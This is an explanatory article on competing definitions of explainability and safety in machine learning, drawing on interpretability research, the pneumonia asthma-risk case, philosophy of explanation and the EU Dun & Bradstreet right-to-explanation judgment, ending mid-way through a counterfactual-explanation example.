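# How explainability and safety are defined in AI research

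## Why explanation and safety are hard to define

Researchers, courts and regulators want artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be explainable and safe, especially systems built by machine learning rather than from hand-written rules. Explainability concerns how far people can explain why a system produced an output or behaves as it does, and safety concerns the harm that using the system can cause. Neither term has an agreed definition, so a bank that must explain a refused loan to a customer may meet that duty under one definition and breach it under another. The same is true of a company that must show that a model is safe enough to release.

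People often ask for an explanation because they hope it will show whether a system is safe. Whether it can depends on what counts as an explanation. Discussions of this question often use two related terms. *Interpretability* means how well a person can understand how a model works, though researchers define it in competing ways and many treat it as a synonym of explainability. *Transparency* means openness to inspection, either of the model itself or of how its developers made and use it.

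### Models, inputs and harm

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) gives the example of a model that names the animal in a photograph. Developers collect photographs with correct labels, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developers then test the model on photographs they kept out of training.

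Current language systems are built on neural networks. Most of a neural network's parameters are *weights*, which set how strongly one unit affects the next and normally stay fixed once training ends. *Activations* are the values the units take while the network processes a particular input, so they differ from input to input. Anyone with full access to a network can read every weight and activation, but none of these numbers is labeled with its meaning.

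An *input distribution* is the set of inputs a model receives and how often each kind occurs. Every test score depends on the input distribution used in the test. An animal classifier that does well on daylight photographs may do badly on pictures from a night camera, and researchers can't tell this from the daylight score alone.

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. *Harm* is damage, such as an injury or a lost livelihood. A *hazard* is something that could lead to harm. *Risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity. If a self-driving car detects pedestrians poorly in fog, that weakness is a hazard and a pedestrian's injury is a harm. The risk depends on how often the car drives in fog among pedestrians and how badly it would hurt them. Calling a system safe therefore usually means that its risk is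 acceptably low, but researchers disagree about which harms to count and how low the risk must be.

### The argument from incompleteness

One widely cited argument directly connects explanation to safety. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a person can understand. They ask why anyone would need it when developers can measure how often a model is right.

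Doshi-Velez and Kim start from what people want of a system besides accuracy, such as safety, privacy and freedom from discrimination. Developers can compute accuracy, but they often cannot fully quantify these other requirements. Nobody can list every test that a semi-autonomous car would have to pass, or every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that for complex tasks, the complete system is almost never fully testable, because there are too many possible inputs to run through and developers may not recognise every bad output in advance. Sometimes the goal itself is incomplete. For example, a clinical system may be designed to lower cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment.

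They call this gap *incompleteness* and distinguish it from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, and a statistician can report a wide margin of error for a model trained on too little data. Incompleteness can't be measured this way, because if the developers never thought of a certain kind of accident, no figure in their results will account for it.

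"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" describes explanation as a "popular fallback" when people cannot test for a requirement directly. They can instead look at the system's reasoning and check whether it respects the requirement. A doctor who sees that a diagnosis rests on the hospital's name printed on an X-ray knows that something is wrong, even if no test would have revealed it.

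On this argument, a system can be safe without explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples of systems that need none include postal-code sorting, advertising servers and even aircraft collision avoidance, where mistakes can kill. Collision avoidance needs no explanation because engineers have studied the problem well and validated the system in real use. Explanation is needed when the consequences are serious and nobody can completely specify or test the requirements. The need can therefore shrink as researchers learn to specify more requirements. By 2017, fairness and privacy researchers had already formalised some of their criteria and could work on them without needing explanations from models.

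The argument holds only if the explanation accurately shows the reasoning the model used and the person reading it can tell good reasoning from bad. If either condition fails, people can approve a system without having actually checked it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Research on language processing has standard terms for two properties of an explanation. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and *plausibility* is how convincing it is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers routinely confuse the two. One example in the paper is a component that writes a reason for each of a model's decisions, after training on reasons written by humans. The component will write reasons that people find sensible, but nothing in its training ties them to what the model computed.

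The confusion can cause harm. In another of the paper's examples, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge would at least distrust one that looked like nonsense.

Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model's reasoning by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve people's decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking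 highlights and do better at their task, even though none of the highlights reflect the model's reasoning.

Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and each test relies on an assumption. One common method deletes the words that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the model's output changes. This assumes that different words contribute to the output independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse. Another test counts an explanation method as unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. This assumes that models with the same predictions use the same reasoning, which is doubtful because two programs can sort the same list correctly using different procedures.

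Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a strict yes-or-no standard of faithfulness would fail every method, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. They propose degrees of faithfulness instead, perhaps specific to a task or to a region of similar inputs, so that researchers could say when an explanation is faithful enough to use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about faithfulness, still describes measuring it as an open validation problem, with the conclusions from different proxy tests varying across tasks and models. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that before anyone uses interpretability to evaluate a model, its methods must yield falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims. This is a sensible demand on the accuracy of explanations, but it leaves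 open whether the people reading them can judge them.

### Three ways to evaluate an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. *Application-grounded* evaluation puts real users on the real task. To evaluate explanations from a diagnostic model, researchers have doctors use the explanations while making diagnoses and see whether they catch more errors. An important baseline is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they directly test whether the system serves its purpose.

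*Human-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with people doing a simplified task, so researchers can recruit members of the public instead of specialists. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what change to the input would produce a different one. In a simpler design, participants see two explanations and choose the better one.

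*Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. Researchers choose a formal proxy for quality, such as the number of features a model uses, and compare methods on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when earlier human studies have shown that the proxy corresponds to something that benefits people. For instance, researchers might treat shallow decision trees as interpretable because people in earlier experiments could follow them.

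These evaluations were designed to test whether explanations are understandable and useful, and none of them guarantees faithfulness. The punctuation-mark system would do well in an application-grounded study. Asking people which of two explanations they prefer comes close to measuring plausibility, and counting features measures brevity. Forward simulation comes closer to testing faithfulness, since participants can only succeed if the explanation carries information about the model's behaviour, but an explanation can help people predict a model's output correctly while giving the wrong reason for it.

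### What philosophers mean by an explanation

Explanation is hard to define partly because philosophers of science, as Räz notes, have worked on it for decades without agreeing on a theory. AI researchers have mostly relied on their own sense of what a good explanation looks like. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, criticises this habit, arguing that experts in a model are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user. Three philosophical accounts of explanation recur, openly or not, in the technical definitions.

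In the oldest of these accounts, explaining something means deriving it from laws. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, start with the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops because the glass warms and expands before the heat reaches the mercury. It then rises because mercury expands more than glass. The explanation consists of statements of particular conditions, C₁ to Cₖ (the tube is glass, it holds mercury, the water is hot), and general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ (how glass and mercury expand, how slowly glass conducts heat). Together these must logically entail E, the description of the event. The laws must be necessary for the derivation, and the statements must be empirically testable and true.

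Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that explanation and prediction have the same form. In their view, an explanation of an event is fully adequate only if someone who had it beforehand could have predicted the event. "The car overturned because a tyre blew out" is not fully adequate, since many cars have blowouts without overturning.

A neural network fits this account surprisingly well. Its weights, its input and the rules for combining them entail its output exactly, so a complete list of them comes close to a perfect derivation. But the list would contain billions of numbers and would not help anyone understand the output. Derivation therefore ensures that an explanation is accurate, but not that the human reader Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind can understand it.

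It also allows irrelevant facts to count as explanations. Woodward (2000) describes a well-known counterexample in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and Mr Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he fails to get pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills don't explain why Mr Jones fails to get pregnant, because he still wouldn't have become pregnant if he had stopped taking them.

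Woodward concludes that an explanation has to answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions. The gas law PV = nRT explains the pressure in a sealed rigid container because it also gives the pressure that would have resulted from another temperature or volume. The changes in question must be *interventions*. An intervention on a variable X, made to learn whether X affects Y, satisfies four conditions:

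- It changes the value of X, and nothing else is responsible for that change.
- The relationship under test predicts that Y will change as a result.
- It affects Y only by way of X.
- It is not correlated with other causes of Y, apart from those that lie on the causal path through X.

A barometer's reading is correlated with storms because air pressure drives both. If someone picked a reading at random and fixed the dial there, storms would occur just as they would have otherwise, so the reading does not explain them. Researchers can run the equivalent test inside a neural network by setting an activation to a chosen value and watching the output, with a precision that is possible in few other sciences.

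The remaining account focuses on the person asking for an explanation. According to Räz, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen was probably the first to stress, in 1980, that explanations are contrastive, meaning that they say why one thing happened rather than another. Someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why Adam ate it rather than someone else, or why he ate an apple rather than something else, and an answer to one question can be useless for the other.

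Lewis's *Causal Explanation* argues that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history, which is enormous. The causes of a car crash include the icy road, the bald tyre and the drunk driver, but also the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Asking why one event happened rather than another narrows the request to information that distinguishes the actual causal history from the alternatives. Lewis can explain why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford or Uppsala by saying that Monash University invited him. His liking for good friends and plenty of trains was also a cause, but it would have been a cause of the other trips too.

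Miller, who surveyed more than 250 social-science publications on explanation for AI researchers, reports that people do explain in this way. They expect one or two causes, selected with some bias, and they tailor their explanations to what they think the listener believes. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. A borrower who is refused a loan wants to know why the answer was no instead of yes, and perhaps which small change would have reversed it. Räz objects that some good explanations have no contrast. For example, if a model is a simple formula with few variables, one can explain its output by giving the formula.

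An explanation can be tailored too closely to its audience. Lewis insists that telling people what they hope to hear has no merit at all, not even a small merit outweighed by its falsehood. An explanation has merit when it truthfully addresses the question they asked. The same distinction separates an explanation that is faithful and easy to follow from one that is merely plausible.

### Four questions for any definition

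These disputes suggest four questions to put to any proposed definition of explainability or safety.

1. What does it apply to? An explanation may concern a single output, the model's behaviour over an input distribution, the weights, or the training procedure. An accurate account of one refused loan shows little about the next applicant. A definition of safety, likewise, may cover the model alone or the model together with the people and equipment around it.
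2. For what purpose? A borrower who wants to reverse a refusal, a doctor deciding at the bedside and an engineer looking for hazards need different information, and have different amounts of time to take it in.
3. How is it scored? The measure may be a human experiment, a formal calculation or an expert's judgement, and the result may be a yes or no or a matter of degree.
4. Could a system that lacks the property still pass? The punctuation-mark highlighter passes a test of usefulness with explanations that are all false. A model can likewise pass every item on a list of safety tests and still cause harm on an input that nobody thought to include.

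## Definitions of interpretability tested on a pneumonia model

Researchers often illustrate the value of interpretability with a medical project from the mid-1990s. The project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes why the project rejected its most accurate models and reports what a new analysis of the data found two decades later. The models from this case meet some definitions of interpretability but not others.

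### The rule that asthma lowers risk

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted features. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On a second dataset, the network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's.

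Another method learned if-then rules, which were less accurate than the networks but which people could read. One was HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x), meaning that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than those without. Doctors believe the opposite, since asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous.

The rule nevertheless described a real pattern. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

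The researchers could not see directly whether the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but inferred that the networks had. Caruana and colleagues treated this as certain in 2015, and Caruana later called it probable. The researchers could have repaired this one fault, for instance by removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because they did not know what else needed repair. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned to send them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing a single visible weight.

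### What an additive model revealed

Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset with a *generalized additive model* that includes pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the predicted probability of death. The function g converts it into log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of dying to the probability of surviving. Each fⱼ turns one feature, such as age, into a risk score, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. The model adds these scores to a baseline, β₀. Logistic regression is the special case with no pairs, where every fⱼ is a straight line. In the additive model, each fⱼ can be any curve, and a doctor can look at its graph.

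For example, a baseline risk of 10% corresponds to log odds of −2.197. If every other score is zero, being under 50 adds about −0.27, which lowers the risk to about 8%, and being 86 adds about 0.35, which raises it to about 14%.

The dataset described 14,199 patients using 46 features, and 10.86% of the patients died. The final model had 56 terms, one for each feature and one for each of 10 selected pairs of features. Caruana and colleagues compared it with other methods on 4,352 patients kept out of training. They also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, using a much larger dataset.

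| Method | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single features | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The table does not include a neural network. In the earlier study, a neural network scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression. The same lead here would put it near 0.86, roughly level with the additive model, but this estimate combines results from two studies.

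The additive model had also learned the asthma pattern. It predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS abstract of a conference talk, says Caruana believes the 1990s network had learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had suspected this, because the rule-based system had produced no such rules. Reading the rule-based system had therefore given an incomplete picture of what the network might have learned from similar data.

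A doctor can correct the additive model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises risk. But the data include too few asthmatic patients who went without intensive treatment to estimate how much asthma should raise it. The corrected model would also probably score slightly worse on the usual test, because the held-out patients came from the same hospitals and received the same kind of care.

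### Transparent models and post hoc explanations

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation. Post hoc methods, as Beisbart and Räz explain in *Philosophy of science at sea* (2022), study the relation between a trained model's inputs and outputs without answering how the model works. Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

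- *Simulatability*: a person can work through the whole calculation, from input to prediction, in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and step has a meaning that a person can grasp.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will reach a single best solution.

A patient doctor could simulate the additive pneumonia model by reading 56 values off its graphs and adding them. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so nobody could simulate it in a reasonable time, but it is still decomposable because each term is one graph. A small neural network might be easier to simulate than the readmission model, but its hidden units would have no obvious medical meaning. Algorithmic transparency would not have helped with the asthma problem, because the training procedures worked as intended and the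 problem was in what the data recorded.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and build interpretable ones instead. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for people to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Her main objection is that a post hoc explanation only approximates the model. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be just as complicated, so a readable one must be wrong somewhere, and its reader may not know where. Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate, and points out that companies can profit from keeping models opaque.

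The pneumonia results support Rudin's claim about accuracy, at least for a table of 46 medically meaningful features. They are weaker evidence about images or text, where a single pixel or word may mean little. In the tutorial *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) note that rule-based models work only if the original features are themselves interpretable. They add that such models may be harder to read than people expect, and show decision trees growing until the audience can no longer follow them.

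### Whether explanation or interpretation comes first

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that neural networks have always been explainable. They take four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science, including Hempel and Oppenheim's derivation from laws, and point out that none of them limits complexity, so a deduction with a million premises still counts as a deduction even though it is harder to follow than one with three.

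Erasmus and colleagues use the example of an 18-layer network that classifies the density of breast tissue in mammograms. As with any network, a full list of its inputs, weights and rules would explain a classification, though few people could understand it. They conclude that complexity prevents understanding, which depends partly on the person, but does not prevent explanation. They call turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand *interpretation*.

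One way to interpret an explanation is to make it cover fewer cases. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of its input, h(x) = |x|. For positive inputs, the simpler function f(x) = x explains every output. This explanation is *local* because it covers only some of the outputs the original did. It fails for an input of −1, for example.

By this definition, the project's researchers could already explain their neural networks and lacked only an interpretation. Beisbart and Räz find the distinction "rather stipulative". Computer scientists work hard to make models explainable, which would be odd if every network already were. They also do not usually start with an explanation that needs simplifying, because they want to understand the model itself. Beisbart and Räz prefer to treat the two words as synonyms and define both through understanding. They are right about ordinary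 usage, but Erasmus and colleagues identify a problem that the word "opaque" can hide. A hospital may have every weight of a network and still not know which patients the network puts at risk.

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, reverse the order of the two ideas. They define interpretability as the ability to understand, at least approximately, how a model works inside and how this leads to its output. Explainability is the ability to map that interpretation onto existing knowledge in the field. A person must therefore interpret at least part of a model before explaining it.

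Interpretability in this sense concerns a model's form, so Newton's law of gravity would be equally interpretable if the gravitational constant had a different value. Explainability depends on what else people know. For example, astrophysicists use simple formulas fitted to simulations to describe how dark matter is spread through a galaxy's halo. They know exactly how each parameter changes a formula's curve, but they cannot explain why the curve has that shape, so the formulas are interpretable but not fully explainable.

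The asthma term was easy to interpret from the start because it was a number in a sum, but it made no medical sense until someone connected it with how hospitals treat asthmatic patients. That knowledge made the term explainable without changing the model.

Even within physics, definitions of interpretability differ. Gambhir and colleagues call it "entirely data and domain-knowledge agnostic". *Machine Learning for Multi-messenger Probes of New Physics and Cosmology* (2026), a review from the same year, says that only transparency is independent in this way and that interpretability always involves the data. The difference matters for the additive model's heart-rate graph, which was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The dataset contained no patients with a recorded rate in that range, apparently because normal rates were coded as 0. Without the data, a reader who knew the model's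 form could still mistake the flat section for a finding about healthy hearts.

### Explanations for an audience and a purpose

A definition can also refer to the people who will use the explanation. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) define an explanation of a model M as a representation of M in a language L, for an audience A and a purpose P. They call a model explainable if some explanation represents it accurately, uses language the audience understands, and achieves the purpose.

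To test whether a model meets this definition, the person making the case for the model divides it into parts and gives a hypothesis about what each part does, with evidence for it. The evidence can be a mathematical derivation or an experiment, such as removing the part and observing the change, as long as the audience accepts the method. The explanation must cover every part (*structural coverage*) and how the parts combine (*compositional coverage*).

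A regression with five features passes because a reader can grasp that five factors add up. In a regression with 10,000 features, each coefficient is easy to explain, but "all 10,000 add up" gives most audiences no useful picture of the whole. Such a model can pass only if someone finds meaningful groups of features. Merry and colleagues did this for PREDICT, a heart-disease risk model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. They explained its 12 predictors one by one, combined them into four clinical groups, and then explained how the groups produce a patient's risk.

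Dense neural networks, where every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, do badly on the test. Merry and colleagues consider a network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 units and 1 output. Its 336 connections have 2³³⁶ possible subsets, about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹, and the network's structure doesn't suggest which of them do something meaningful. That is too many subsets to check one by one, though a cleverer search may still be possible. Merry and colleagues present the test as sufficient, not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable.

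The definitions classify the same models in opposite ways. Erasmus and colleagues count the pneumonia network as explainable, while Gambhir and colleagues rank neural networks as barely interpretable, which leaves little to explain. The additive model with its asthma term meets the definition of Merry and colleagues for an audience that can read the graphs, because the hypothesis "asthma lowers the predicted risk" is true of the model. For Gambhir and colleagues, the asthma term is not explainable until someone supplies the missing knowledge about intensive care. A hospital that required "explainable" models could therefore approve or reject either one, depending on the definition it used.

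Opinion is similarly divided on whether the readmission model is interpretable. Caruana and colleagues call it surprisingly intelligible because a doctor can sort its terms by their effect on one patient and often needs fewer than 100 of them. Explaining the whole model to the same doctor would require groupings of terms, which Caruana and colleagues did not provide.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

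Merry and colleagues accept that a model can be "inherently explainable but wrong", because they test only whether the explanation is true of the model. The asthma rule is a harder case because it was true of both the model and the data, yet following it would have harmed patients.

Suppose pneumonia kills 20% of asthmatic patients who stay at home, 5% of those in intensive care and 11% of patients without asthma. If hospitals send every asthmatic patient to intensive care, the data will show death rates of 5% with asthma and 11% without. A model that learns these rates correctly estimates the risk of death under the usual care, but the hospital needs to know the risk without admission, which is 20% for asthmatic patients. Sending patients home is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and the correlation between asthma and survival does not hold under it.

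Whether the model is good therefore depends on its use. In slides for another talk, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired model as correct for actuarial work and good for health insurers, but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the care that patients will actually receive, while a doctor choosing that care needs to know how each option would change a patient's risk, which the model did not estimate.

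In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) use a spam filter to separate the two kinds of question. A user can ask how the filter tells spam from normal email, or what actually makes the two different. They argue that current explanation algorithms can only answer questions that reduce to representing the model as a simple function of attributes with known meanings. These algorithms can help with the first question, but their answer may not answer the second.

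Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better models and better explanations cannot close this gap by themselves. Reliability compares the model's predictions with the real phenomenon's outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither measures whether the model reaches its outcomes in the same way as the phenomenon. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model therefore cannot establish a cause without other evidence, such as an established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself.

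Oh and Jin write about post hoc explanations, but the pneumonia case extends their point to models that are interpretable by design. The additive model predicted deaths well and needs no separate explanation that could be unfaithful to it, but its asthma term was still a bad guide to admission. Caruana and colleagues warn that people are tempted to interpret readable models causally. Their graph of risk against age jumps at about 67. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that retirement changed people's activity or insurance, but the model cannot confirm this.

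The asthma rule attracted attention because it contradicted what doctors knew. A misleading pattern that matched their expectations might have gone unnoticed. Kim and Doshi-Velez, who use the asthma rule as an example, write that "interpretability is not safety" but can help expose safety problems. One dangerous rule was reason enough not to use the model as it stood. To show that the model was safe, doctors would have had to check all its terms against independent medical knowledge, and then see what happened when hospitals acted on its predictions.

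### Vague goals and the defence of post hoc methods

Critics also argue that explainability research doesn't specify what explanations are for. Renftle and colleagues describe a common argument that a model lacks some capability, such as explainability, and that people will trust the model once an algorithm supplies it. The capability is usually not defined precisely, and nobody shows that it produces trust. An explanation may fail to convince people, and they may trust a system for other reasons, such as its past performance or the reputation of whoever recommends it.

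In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) argue that researchers in explainable AI (XAI) propose techniques without a purpose and defend them with attractive pictures or benchmarks of their own design. Freiesleben and König consider trust a poor goal because an explanation can increase trust in a model even when that trust is unwarranted. They want explanations to help people decide whether to trust a model. The asthma rule did this by giving the pneumonia researchers a reason to distrust their most accurate models.

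A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Freiesleben and König show that what it should include depends on its purpose. An explanation meant to help someone get a better decision next time should leave out age, because nobody can become younger. But age may be the most important thing to include if the person wants to challenge the decision as discriminatory.

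Researchers still make this complaint. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) attributes the field's failures to confusion about causation and levels of explanation, and to five false assumptions. Srinivas (2026) wrote *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* to introduce a position paper of the same title, written with researchers from universities and industry.

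Freiesleben and König do not reject post hoc methods, however. Every readable explanation leaves something out, but different methods can describe different aspects of the same model. The pneumonia case partly supports this view. If the researchers had switched the asthma input on and off for many patients and compared the network's predictions, they would probably have found the pattern without examining the weights. They could have tested the other features the same way, although dangerous combinations would have been harder to find. Freiesleben and König also warn against testing a model in regions where it had no training data, as varying a patient's heart rate between 40 and 120 would have done.

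Oh (2024) defends post hoc explanations more broadly in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, though only for scientific research. Science often advances with simplified models that are not strictly true, and Oh argues that post hoc explanations can play the same role if researchers state the limits of these explanations and test the ideas they suggest. Oh replies to Rudin that an interpretable model is itself only an approximation of the world, and that if people can learn from such a model, they can also learn from an imperfect explanation of a model.

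Oh's main example is a study of pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Researchers trained models on microscope images and used several post hoc methods to see what they relied on. The best model relied more on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures than on the insulin-producing beta cells that most theories of the disease emphasise. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the tissue directly and found that clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

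The direct measurements gave the researchers evidence that did not depend on the explanation being faithful. The measurements established an association, but it remains a hypothesis that the fat cells affect the disease. Oh acknowledges relying on a single case study and not having turned the required limits into measurable criteria. In the later paper with Jin, Oh is more cautious and allows post hoc explanations to suggest hypotheses only when outside evidence supports them. The defence also applies less well to hospital admissions, because the diabetes researchers could check their idea on stored tissue before it affected anyone's treatment, whereas a hospital that acted directly on the asthma rule would have been testing it on patients.

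## The Dun & Bradstreet credit case and explanation in law

European Union law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions about them. The leading judgment on what that explanation must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union issued on 27 February 2025. The dispute began with a phone contract costing €10 a month.

### A refused phone contract

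A mobile operator in Austria refused a contract to a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, because an automated credit assessment had rated her not creditworthy. The company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had carried out the assessment. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain its reasoning to her.

Her claim rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If a company is allowed to make such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

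Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied a score, and the phone company had turned CK down. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had ruled that a score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

Dun & Bradstreet told CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It argued that trade secrecy freed it from saying more. An Austrian federal court rejected this in 2019, but the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although it had told CK nothing new. CK sued again. This time the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert, who said that CK should receive at least four things:

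- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. There was good reason to check, because the information CK had received described her credit standing as very good, while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

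### What the Court required

Lawyers had long disputed whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, which is not binding by itself. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wrote in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that no legally binding right existed. The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) does provide "a genuine right to an explanation".

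The Court interpreted the right in light of its purpose, which is to let people comment on a decision and contest it. They cannot do so effectively unless they understand the reasons for the decision. The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must also be able to understand how the company used the data.

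Handing over the algorithm does not meet this test, because the Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A full list of a neural network's weights, which Erasmus and colleagues would accept as an explanation, would therefore not meet the legal test. The Court also held that a model's complexity does not relieve a company, such as a lender, of the duty to explain it.

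The words "actually applied" also rule out an explanation that misdescribes the profiling. If the profiling behind the refusal differed from the equal-weighting calculation described to CK, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference and how it reached the actual result. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanation must be faithful as well as easy to follow.

For credit profiles, the Court of Justice suggested that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. It did not say which differences or how many, and it left the decision in CK's case to the Vienna court.

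Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court could also compare the explanation with the real formula, which CK may never be able to do.

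### Counterfactual explanations

The Court's suggestion resembles a 2017 proposal by Wachter and colleagues. In their example, a borrower who earns £30,000 learns that the lender would have offered the loan at an income of £45,000. They define a *counterfactual explanation* as a statement that a model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned score p′ if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the new values are as close as possible to the original ones.

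This can be written formally. Let f be the model and x the applicant's data, with f(x) = refuse. A counterfactual is any altered data x′ for which f(x′) = grant. The closest counterfactual is the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), where d measures the size of the change. One simple measure adds up the changes in all the variables, after dividing each by a scale sⱼ:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / sⱼ

Suppose a lender grants credit when 2I − 3D ≥ 45, where I is yearly income and D is existing debt, both in thousands of euros. An applicant earns €30,000 and owes €10,000. Her score is 60 − 30 = 30, so the lender refuses. Either of two changes would reverse the refusal:

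- With an income of €37,500, her score would be 75 − 30 = 45.
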